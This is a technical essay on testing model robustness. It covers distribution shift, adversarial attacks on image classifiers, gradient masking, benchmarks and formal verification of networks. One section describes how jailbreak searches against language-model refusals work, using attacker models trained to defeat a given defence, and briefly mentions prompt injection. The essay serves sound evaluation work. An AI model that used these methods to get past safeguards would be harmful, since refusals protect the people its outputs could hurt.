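A technique can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. Their effective robustness was positive because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the accuracy predicted from it for the shifted frames was even lower.

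Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness had little or no effect under natural distribution shifts. Larger and more varied training sets helped in several cases, though only by one or two percentage points on ImageNetV2. One network trained on 300 million images was slightly less accurate under shift than expected from its accuracy on the standard test set.

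Current models seem to do a little better, but how much better depends on how one draws the line. *DINOv3* reports 88.4% on the original ImageNet test and 81.4% on ImageNetV2, which is 3.5 points above the 77.9% predicted by the formula of Recht and colleagues. But none of the networks used to fit that formula scored above 83%, and a straight line in plain percentages can't hold indefinitely. A line through AlexNet and the best network that Recht and colleagues tested, drawn on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of being right), predicts 79.7%, which roughly halves the gap to 1.7 points.

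### Language models that read damaged images

The invoice agent has to read scans, so corruption can affect it too. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which accept pictures along with text, by altering the pictures in 133 ways and leaving the questions unchanged. With unaltered pictures, the nine models in the main comparison got 85% to 91% of the questions right on MMBench, a test of visual understanding.

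Most alterations had little effect. At low severity, between 64% and 91% of the corruption types, depending on the model, lowered the score by no more than one point. But every model lost 26 to 34 points on at least one alteration, and the largest losses came from resizing and stretching the image. How damaged an image looked was a poor guide to how much the score would fall. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Flipping the image top to bottom lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at full strength. A wholesaler that tested only for dirty, faded scans could miss errors caused by the software that resizes each page before the model reads it.

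The drops looked much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a harder test with questions from many academic subjects, but the scores there also had less room to fall. The smallest Qwen model scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without them. Its worst drop was 7.4 points, more than the 7.1 points it had gained from the pictures. Testers should always run this no-image baseline, because a model that ignores the picture will look perfectly robust to corruption.

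All 11 were open-weight models (anyone can download them) with at most about 30 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to the largest commercial systems. It is also unclear whether the straight lines hold for such models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated. That needn't contradict the lines, because if every model sat exactly on its line, effective robustness would be zero at every level of accuracy.

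### Which rewordings keep the meaning

A tester can at least limit how much each pixel in a photograph changes, but text has no comparable measure. On a German invoice, "1.000 Euro" means a thousand euros. If a tester translates the invoice into English but leaves the number unchanged, the amount becomes one euro. Someone has to decide whether each edit keeps the meaning, and every result depends on those decisions.

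Rewordings can come from rules, people or another language model. Rules, such as replacing "Dear Sir or Madam" with "Hello", are unlikely to change the meaning but produce a narrow range of variants. People write more natural variants but cost more. A language model can produce thousands of paraphrases in an afternoon, but some will change the meaning, such as the payment requested in an invoice, and a second model that checks them may miss these errors.

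Rewordings that accidentally change the correct answer can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Suppose an agent can only pay or refer invoices, and the answer key lists "pay" for 1,000 reworded invoices, but 20 of the rewordings have changed the correct action to "refer". Scored against the key, the agent fails on 30 invoices. If those include all 20 with the wrong key, the agent made only 10 real mistakes. If they include none of the 20, all 30 are real mistakes and the agent also wrongly paid the 20 it should have referred, for a total of 50. The tester can't tell a 1% failure rate from a 5% one without reading the cases.

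CheckList, the model for the draft standard's targeted tests, sorts tests by their expected result. An invariance test checks that the output stays the same, while a directional test checks that it changes in a particular way. For example, raising the total from €4,900 to €5,100 must trigger a request for approval. Minimum functionality tests use simple cases with known answers, such as a one-line invoice from a listed supplier. The tester applies these tests to one skill at a time (reading numbers, understanding negation, recognising names), which helps to locate a weakness that an overall score would hide.

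Typing errors are the easiest invariance test to automate. The program that inserts them must leave account numbers and amounts unchanged, and random letter swaps may be a poor substitute for the mistakes people make. Taori and colleagues cite work by Belinkov and Bisk on language models, which found that robustness to artificial one-word substitutions carried over to natural ones only to a limited extent.

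Prompt-format tests change a prompt's layout or labels without rewording its content. The tester might turn a list of instructions into a paragraph, reorder the answer options or rename a field in the supplier's record from "IBAN" to "account_no". The wholesaler has more control over format than over paraphrase, because it can freeze its own instructions and test that one format, but suppliers will word their invoices however they like. Format changes belong in the perturbation set only if someone is going to change the format, for instance when a software update alters how the lookup tool returns its data.

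Testers can also alter published benchmark problems, for example by turning an arithmetic question into a template, inserting new names and numbers, and recalculating the answer. A lower score on the new versions may mean that the originals had leaked into the training data, or that the new numbers are harder, much as the ImageNetV2 photographs were. Testers can help distinguish these explanations by keeping the numbers about the same size and checking that people find both versions equally difficult.

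### Separating rewording from chance

Rabanser and colleagues repeated whole tasks and found that a language-model agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an agent handles a particular invoice correctly with probability 0.9, two independent runs with identical wording will have different outcomes 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who runs each wording once and counts the changed outcomes will wrongly attribute all of this variation to the rewording.

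The remedy is to run each wording at least twice. Let *p*₁ be the probability of success with the original wording and *p*₂ with the new one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁), and two runs of the rewording with probability 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). Subtract the average of these from the disagreement between one run of each, and a simple expression remains:

$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]=(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

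In a hypothetical test of 500 invoices, repeated runs disagree on 8% of invoices with the original wording and 10% with the new one, while runs with different wordings disagree on 13%. The excess over the 9% average for repeated runs is 4%, or 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. Rewording therefore changes an invoice's chance of success by roughly 20 percentage points, even though raw disagreement rises only slightly. Some invoices may gain and others lose, so the changes could cancel out in average accuracy.

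With 500 invoices, chance can move that 4% by a couple of points either way. Running each invoice more times helps somewhat, but ten runs of each still cover only 500 invoices. A tester who treats the runs as 5,000 independent cases will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

### From tested shifts to untested ones

Each of these tests supports a claim about the shifts it sampled. For example, the wholesaler can report what share of these invoices version 3 of the agent handled under these rewordings, and over how many runs. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025), a reporting template for models that read industrial sensor data, recommends showing results for each scenario separately, with a curve of performance against severity, and measuring how far each scenario lies from the training data. A customer that rents a model can't measure that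 distance, but it can compare the test invoices with those in last year's mailbox.

Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that progress on ImageNet-C should indicate general robustness because its corruptions are so numerous and diverse. Networks with better ordinary accuracy usually do better under shifts that nobody had in mind when building them, and this straight-line relation is the best evidence for their view. But it doesn't show whether effective robustness, meaning robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, also extends from one kind of shift to another. Taori and colleagues tested this among networks with special training or extra data, and found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Some single corruptions, such as brightness, predicted natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions did,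 but training on them didn't make networks noticeably more robust to those shifts.

A broad set of tests is a reasonable way to choose between two agents, but a weak basis for promising how well either will do on invoices unlike any in the test. To predict the agent's accuracy on Italian invoices from the line, the wholesaler would need other agents' scores on Italian invoices, and anyone who has those invoices can test the agent directly.

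The wholesaler can at least check how well its tests predict the agent's performance on new shifts. It could hide a few shifts from the developers, such as handwritten corrections and one supplier's unusual template, estimate the agent's score on them from all the other tests, and then measure the actual score. If the estimates are off by ten points, it should expect errors at least that large for shifts it hasn't thought of.

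## Searching for the worst input

The invoices in those tests, hidden or not, come from suppliers who want the agent to work. The rule about bank accounts also has to hold against fraudsters, and testing that means searching for the worst input. Researchers learned to do this on image classifiers, and weak searches misled them for years.

### Projected gradient descent

To compute robust accuracy, a tester must know for each input *x* whether the model answers wrongly on any member of the perturbation set *S*(*x*). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is generally infeasible. With the usual limits on pixel changes, it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody knows an efficient method. Testers instead search *S*(*x*) for an input that the model gets wrong.

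"Right or wrong" is a poor guide for a search, because most small changes leave the label as it was. The tester therefore uses a loss *L*, a number that rises as the network becomes less confident in the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right label. It is 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. The worst-case problem is then

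$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(x',y).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to attack this problem. Despite the name, it climbs. If no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, its update rule is

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{S(x)}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇*L* shows, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The tester moves every pixel by a small step *α* in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 0.500 and may change by up to 0.031, and *α* is 0.01. If brightening the pixel keeps raising the loss, its brightness goes to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, and then to 0.531 because 0.540 is out of range. The Fast Gradient Sign Method in the ISO/IEC draft takes one such step,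 while PGD takes many, usually from a random starting point, and recomputes the gradient each time.

### What a successful or failed attack proves

If the network mislabels the final image, the tester has a counterexample that anyone can check, however the search found it. If the label is still right, the tester knows only that this search failed. Suppose a network correctly labels 930 of 1,000 unaltered images, and an attack finds permitted changes that make it mislabel 430 of those. Its robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is then at most 50%. This refutes a claim of 60% but not a claim of 45%, which a better attack might still refute.

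The number of successes the tester needs depends on the criterion. A single success disproves a claim that allows no failures, such as a promise that the invoice agent will never pay an unlisted account.

Proofs give a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. The leaderboard RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, includes one small network with both limits. The network is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images, and attacks fail on 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The tradeoff is that it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Most networks on the list have only the upper limit, which can be far too high if the attack is weak.

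### Defences that hid the gradient

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the search had no useful gradient to follow. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to the input then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input, although a larger change within the permitted range may still alter the label. Researchers call this gradient masking.

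*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against a white-box attacker (one with full access to the network), but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

The attacks recovered a usable gradient. Where a defence contains a step like rounding, the tester runs the step normally but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This works because the rounded image is close to the original. Where a defence adds randomness, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. Adversarial training, a defence that attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images, did not mask its gradients. One version still classified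 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

Masking can also arise by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a network whose scores were so large that it gave the right label a probability of almost exactly 1. Rounding then set nearly the whole gradient to zero, so PGD found few adversarial inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any labels, and the measured robustness fell sharply.

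*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- An attack that only queries the network beats one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Raising the permitted change doesn't raise the success rate.

Some researchers began to assume that a defence showing none of the five signs was free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list doesn't cover every case, as *Obfuscated Gradients* had cautioned. An auditor who sees one of the signs should distrust the result, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that there is no masking.

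Developers responded to the 2018 results, and by 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive attack, a search for failures designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all using only well-known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that didn't track the attack's success, so even a perfect search would have failed. The new attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

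Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. But they chose them before knowing the results, and reviewers had accepted all 13 papers. An adaptive test by the developer is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and an auditor should want one from somebody who benefits from breaking the defence.

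### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is an ensemble that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant, which avoids the rounding problem. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses no gradients, so it can work where they are masked, and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

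Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the reduction was more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its baseline and ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has reported for it. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input, because no standard attack is reliable on them. A language model that samples its words would be excluded because its output is random.

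In April 2026 the top network on a CIFAR-10 robustness leaderboard classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% when no pixel could change by more than 8/255 (about 0.031). An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. The leaderboard seems to have stalled, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on it newer than 2024. *VanillaBench* also found that robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

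The same leaderboard shows why a fixed test isn't enough. Four entries add a component to a network that is also listed separately, so readers can compare robust accuracy with and without the component.

| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
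| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on a CIFAR-100 network | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four modified networks score above the originals under AutoAttack, but below them under an attack that takes the added component into account. For MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, testers used PGD with the same workaround they use for rounding. For the neural ODE block, they used the original network to make the altered images, then tested the modified network on them. The comparison is a little unfair because testers may not have attacked the original networks as thoroughly, but it is still hard to see any gain from the components.

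AutoAttack automatically flags results that may be unreliable. It flagged the neural ODE network but none of the three networks with MeanSparse. Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, and so lists the CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench ranks second as the most robust. Bunzel's best ImageNet score, 62.12%, is also for a network with MeanSparse and may be too high for the same reason.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences they studied. A fixed test also lets developers select, deliberately or not, designs that happen to survive its particular attacks, such as the four in AutoAttack. AutoAttack works well as a first screen, to rule out weak defences before a person attacks the ones that pass.

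### Attacks on a language model's refusals

For a language model without tools, the behaviour under test is often refusal. The tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model fulfils. HarmBench, a common test set, has 400 such requests. The tester should also send harmless requests that sound alarming, to detect a model that refuses everything.

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to fulfil a request it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. For jailbreaks, the perturbation set is every text that might surround the request, and nobody can write down its limits.

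PGD is much less effective on text. Text comes in whole tokens, so the tester can't move a word by 0.01 in a promising direction, and a small change of wording can alter the reply unpredictably. One well-known gradient method needs 256,000 queries to tune 20 added tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) considers such methods still unreliable and generally prefers searches that work on the text directly. A second language model proposes wordings, the tester scores the replies, and the best attempts guide the next round. The second model can also be trained on the scores to get better at attacking the particular defence being tested.

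Developers often skip this search and test against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the chosen attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence adds to every prompt an instruction that was automatically tuned to block known jailbreaks. Two adaptive searches defeated it on 96% and 98% of requests. Some of the 12 protect instead against prompt injection, where the hostile text comes from a third party.

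People remain the strongest attackers of language-model systems. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. With images, by contrast, a program that needs little compute beats any human. A red-teaming report that lists only automated attacks therefore omits the best ones, although people are expensive and vary in skill.

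Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, rather than how much computing it takes to defeat it, so they set no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget. This is the right test for an unqualified claim of robustness. A vendor could make a narrower claim, such as that no attacker succeeds within 1,000 queries, but would then have to explain what prevents an attacker from making more.

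### Success after *k* attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A model that resists 99% of attempts therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. Some automated attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request.

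Real attempts aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Requests differ in difficulty, for example. If a model fulfils two requests out of 100 half the time and never fulfils the other 98, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, as before. But after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on 2% of them, not the 63% that independence would give. At temperature zero, sending the same text again usually produces the same reply, so repeats add little.

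An attacker who learns from each refusal which part of the wording triggered it may have a far better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. If the tester estimates *p* from first attempts, the formula will underestimate this attacker's chance of success.

It is safer to make the attempts, plot the measured success rate against the number of attempts, *k*, and note whether the attacker could see earlier replies. The largest relevant *k* depends on how people access the model. Providers of hosted models may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests, as happened to Schwinn and colleagues (2026) in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep trying for as long as they like.

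### Errors by the judge

Thousands of attempts produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read. Testers therefore use a judge, a language model that labels each reply as harmful or harmless. If *q* is the true share of harmful replies, *t* the share of those that the judge catches, and *u* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

$$t\,q+u\,(1-q).$$

If 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When harmful replies are common, missed ones matter more and the measured rate can be too low. Repeated attempts make false alarms a much bigger problem, because testers normally count an attack as successful once the judge flags any reply to the request. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies at random,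 the measured success rate will be 63% after 100 attempts per request.

Judges usually do well when their developers compare them with human raters. Schwinn and colleagues suspected that attacks produce a distribution shift, since replies to a distorted prompt may look unlike the text on which the judge was validated. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round, but its other counts fit this reading.)

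They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The judges' average accuracy was in the fifties. Moving the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't help. Combining judges didn't help either, and they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

Calling the result a "coin flip" overstates it somewhat, because people labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that any judge classifies correctly, and accuracy over all replies would be higher. But testers count flagged replies as successes, so this is the relevant sample for the attack success rate.

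Schwinn and colleagues correct the measured attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. A measured rate of 80% with a precision of 50% becomes 40%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest after correction. That attack generates a huge number of replies and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, so it also selects for replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

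The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. It also needs human labels for the same attack and model, because the judge's precision varies across attacks and models. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, which is feasible when a tester needs one good counterexample per request rather than a label for every reply. To test the invoice agent's rule about bank accounts, the tester can skip the judge and compare the bank's record of transfers with the approved accounts.

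## Proofs that cover every input in a region

Even if every attack tried on the invoice agent fails, a better attack might still succeed. A formal proof can rule this out for a declared region of inputs. Researchers now produce such proofs for networks with thousands or millions of parameters, and the basic technique is simple enough to do by hand.

### Interval bounds on a small network

A classifier is locally robust at an input *x* with radius *e* if its label stays the same as long as no coordinate of *x* changes by more than *e*. This is the stability property from ISO/IEC 24029, with a box around *x* as the perturbation set.

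Verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, usually work with a margin, which is the score of the right label minus the score of another label. If the margin over every other label stays above zero throughout the box, the network's prediction can't change there.

Take a network with two inputs whose output *y* is such a margin. ReLU, its only nonlinear step, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

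$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

The claim is that *y* stays above 0 when each input moves by at most *e* from the centre (1, 0.5). At the centre, *h*₁ is 1.5, *h*₂ is 0.5 and *y* is 1.

Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1.5 − 2*e*, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 0.5 + 2*e*. For any *e* up to 0.75, ReLU leaves both limits as they are, so

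$$y\ge(1.5-2e)-(0.5+2e)=1-4e.$$

This proves the claim for every *e* below 0.25. The bound is pessimistic because it combines the smallest *h*₁ with the largest *h*₂. No single input produces both, since the first needs a low *x*₁ and the second needs a high *x*₁.

At *e* = 0.3 the interval bound is −0.2, which is inconclusive. It doesn't refute the claim, since the method hasn't found any input where *y* is negative. Splitting the box by the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ settles the question:

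- If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is zero or more, then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂. Since *x*₂ is at least 0.2, *y* is at least 0.4.
- If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9.

So *y* is at least 0.4 in the whole box. The split helps because *x*₁ cancels out in the first case, where plain intervals would still give a lower bound of −0.2. For radius *e*, the same argument gives a lower bound of 1 − 2*e*, so the claim holds for every *e* below 0.5.

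A successful attack gives an upper limit on the true radius. At the centre, changing *x*₁ slightly has no effect on *y*, while lowering *x*₂ reduces it, so projected gradient descent lowers *x*₂. With *e* = 0.6 it reaches (1, −0.1), where *y* is −0.2. Together, the interval proof and this attack show that the true radius is between 0.25 and 0.6. The split raises the lower limit to 0.5. An attack with *e* = 0.5 reaches (1, 0), where *y* is exactly 0, and lowers the upper limit to 0.5 as well. On large networks the two limits often stay apart, because both the proof and the attack run out of time.

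### Solvers, relaxations and splitting

Verifiers for larger networks automate this kind of reasoning. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The tester enters the box, the network's equations and the opposite of the claim, here *y* ≤ 0, as conditions. Any values the solver finds that meet all of them are a counterexample, and if it shows that no such values exist, this proves the claim.

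Mixed-integer programming poses the question as an optimisation problem, namely to find the smallest *y* in the box. It handles ReLU with a switch *d* that must be 0 or 1. Write *z* for *x*₁ − *x*₂, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1 when *e* = 0.3. Then *h*₂ = ReLU(*z*) is equivalent to

$$h_2\ge 0,\quad h_2\ge z,\quad h_2\le 1.1\,d,\quad h_2\le z+0.1\,(1-d).$$

These conditions force *h*₂ = *z* when *d* = 1 and *h*₂ = 0 when *d* = 0. The solver returns 0.4, the true minimum. But every ReLU whose input could have either sign needs its own switch, and 50 switches have about 10¹⁵ possible settings. Solvers can skip most settings in practice, but *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the verification problem as NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

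Linear relaxation avoids the switches by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. In the example, the straight line through the two ends of the ReLU's range, (−0.1, 0) and (1.1, 1.1), never falls below the ReLU. Therefore *h*₂ ≤ (11/12)(*z* + 0.1), and

$$y\ge x_1+x_2-\tfrac{11}{12}(x_1-x_2+0.1)=\tfrac{1}{12}x_1+\tfrac{23}{12}x_2-\tfrac{11}{120}.$$

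The right-hand side is smallest at *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. This proves the claim without a split. The method keeps *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the formula until the end, so most of *x*₁ cancels, whereas interval bounds do not record how each number depends on the inputs.

| Method | Lower bound on *y* at *e* = 0.3 | Proves the claim for *e* below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | 0.25 |
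| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | about 0.417 |
| Splitting on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Branch and bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier computes a bound for the whole box and stops if the bound is above zero. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose sign is uncertain, splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts it has proven and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs this procedure on a graphics processor and tunes the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds.

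*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines two properties of a verifier. A sound verifier returns "true" only when the property holds, and a complete one returns "true" whenever it holds. Completeness alone is not useful, because a program that always printed "true" would be complete. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the case *e* = 0.3 shows. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic.

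### Results from VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each test case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an undecided case, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of cases. α,β-CROWN won, deciding about 95% of the 2,699 cases in the main track. It decided 92% when we exclude one set of tiny sentence classifiers, which accounts for 1,080 of the cases. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets, including some from outside the main track.

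| Task | Parameters in the largest network | Time limit per case | Proven | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Pictures in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 3.8 million | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Pictures in 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
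| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small vision transformers | 76,000 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | at most 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much faster verifiers have become. When researchers first checked these properties, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools decided all 186 cases within the time limit of about two minutes per case.

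A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided every VGGNet-16 case, partly because some of the properties let only one pixel change. Three tools also decided all 21 cases for image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers that vary.

The shares also depend on how the proposers chose the cases. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. If a tool decides 62.5% of the transformer cases, that figure applies only to images that neither method could settle, not to ordinary images.

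Local robustness is the most common property to prove, but there are others. In one set of problems, a network that predicts quantities inside a database must give a larger output for a larger input. In another, a network that plans electricity flows must not break the grid's limits by more than a fixed amount. A third requires safety networks for control tasks to meet their conditions over the whole range of states, not just around sample inputs. Proofs are well suited to control systems because engineers can write down what safe behaviour is. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue that good test performance is not enough for controllers in cars, robots and power systems, and that many earlier verification methods either depend on special assumptions or scale poorly. The competition's main stability problem for a flying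 robot has six inputs and a network of 275 parameters.

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when the field had grown to 13 tools and 3,618 cases, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took second place with Vibecheck, which they built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear relaxation without any splitting, came ninth. A new specification language lets testers state properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network. The largest network in the organisers' list of sizes still had 138 million parameters.

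### Wrong proofs

Running the network can confirm a counterexample but not a proof of robustness, so a bug in the verifier can go unnoticed for years, especially if attacks on the same network also fail.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with known flaws. Its developers trained networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting attacks on most others, so that the usual preliminary attack would miss the planted errors and the verifier would have to attempt a proof. Any proof of robustness for a region that contains a planted error is wrong. The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

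The 2025 competition used 50 cases of this kind, all of which had a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported proofs for 12 cases, while CORA found none and wrongly reported proofs for 18. The team behind α,β-CROWN had proposed this set, which makes its perfect score less impressive, but the other tools' false proofs are errors regardless of who chose the cases.

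The organisers scored the competition under two rules because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The exact rule required the violation to reappear exactly on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant rule allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for their false proofs under the exact rule but lost 150 points for each one under the tolerant rule.

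On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV ranked first under the exact rule and last under the tolerant one, which penalised it for 19 wrong answers. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 cases had both a "proof" and a counterexample. NNV's developers say that the method they use on larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains both the large number of reported proofs and the errors. Under the tolerant rule, five of the seven tools gave at least two wrong answers in the main track, and α,β-CROWN gave none.

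Rounding can cause errors even when the program's logic has no bugs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change a result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A verifier that treats a network's arithmetic as exact can therefore prove a property that holds for the ideal formula but not for the running program. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an adversary can exploit this, using a method that efficiently finds inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims are wrong. They also built networks designed to make an incomplete verifier give wrong results.
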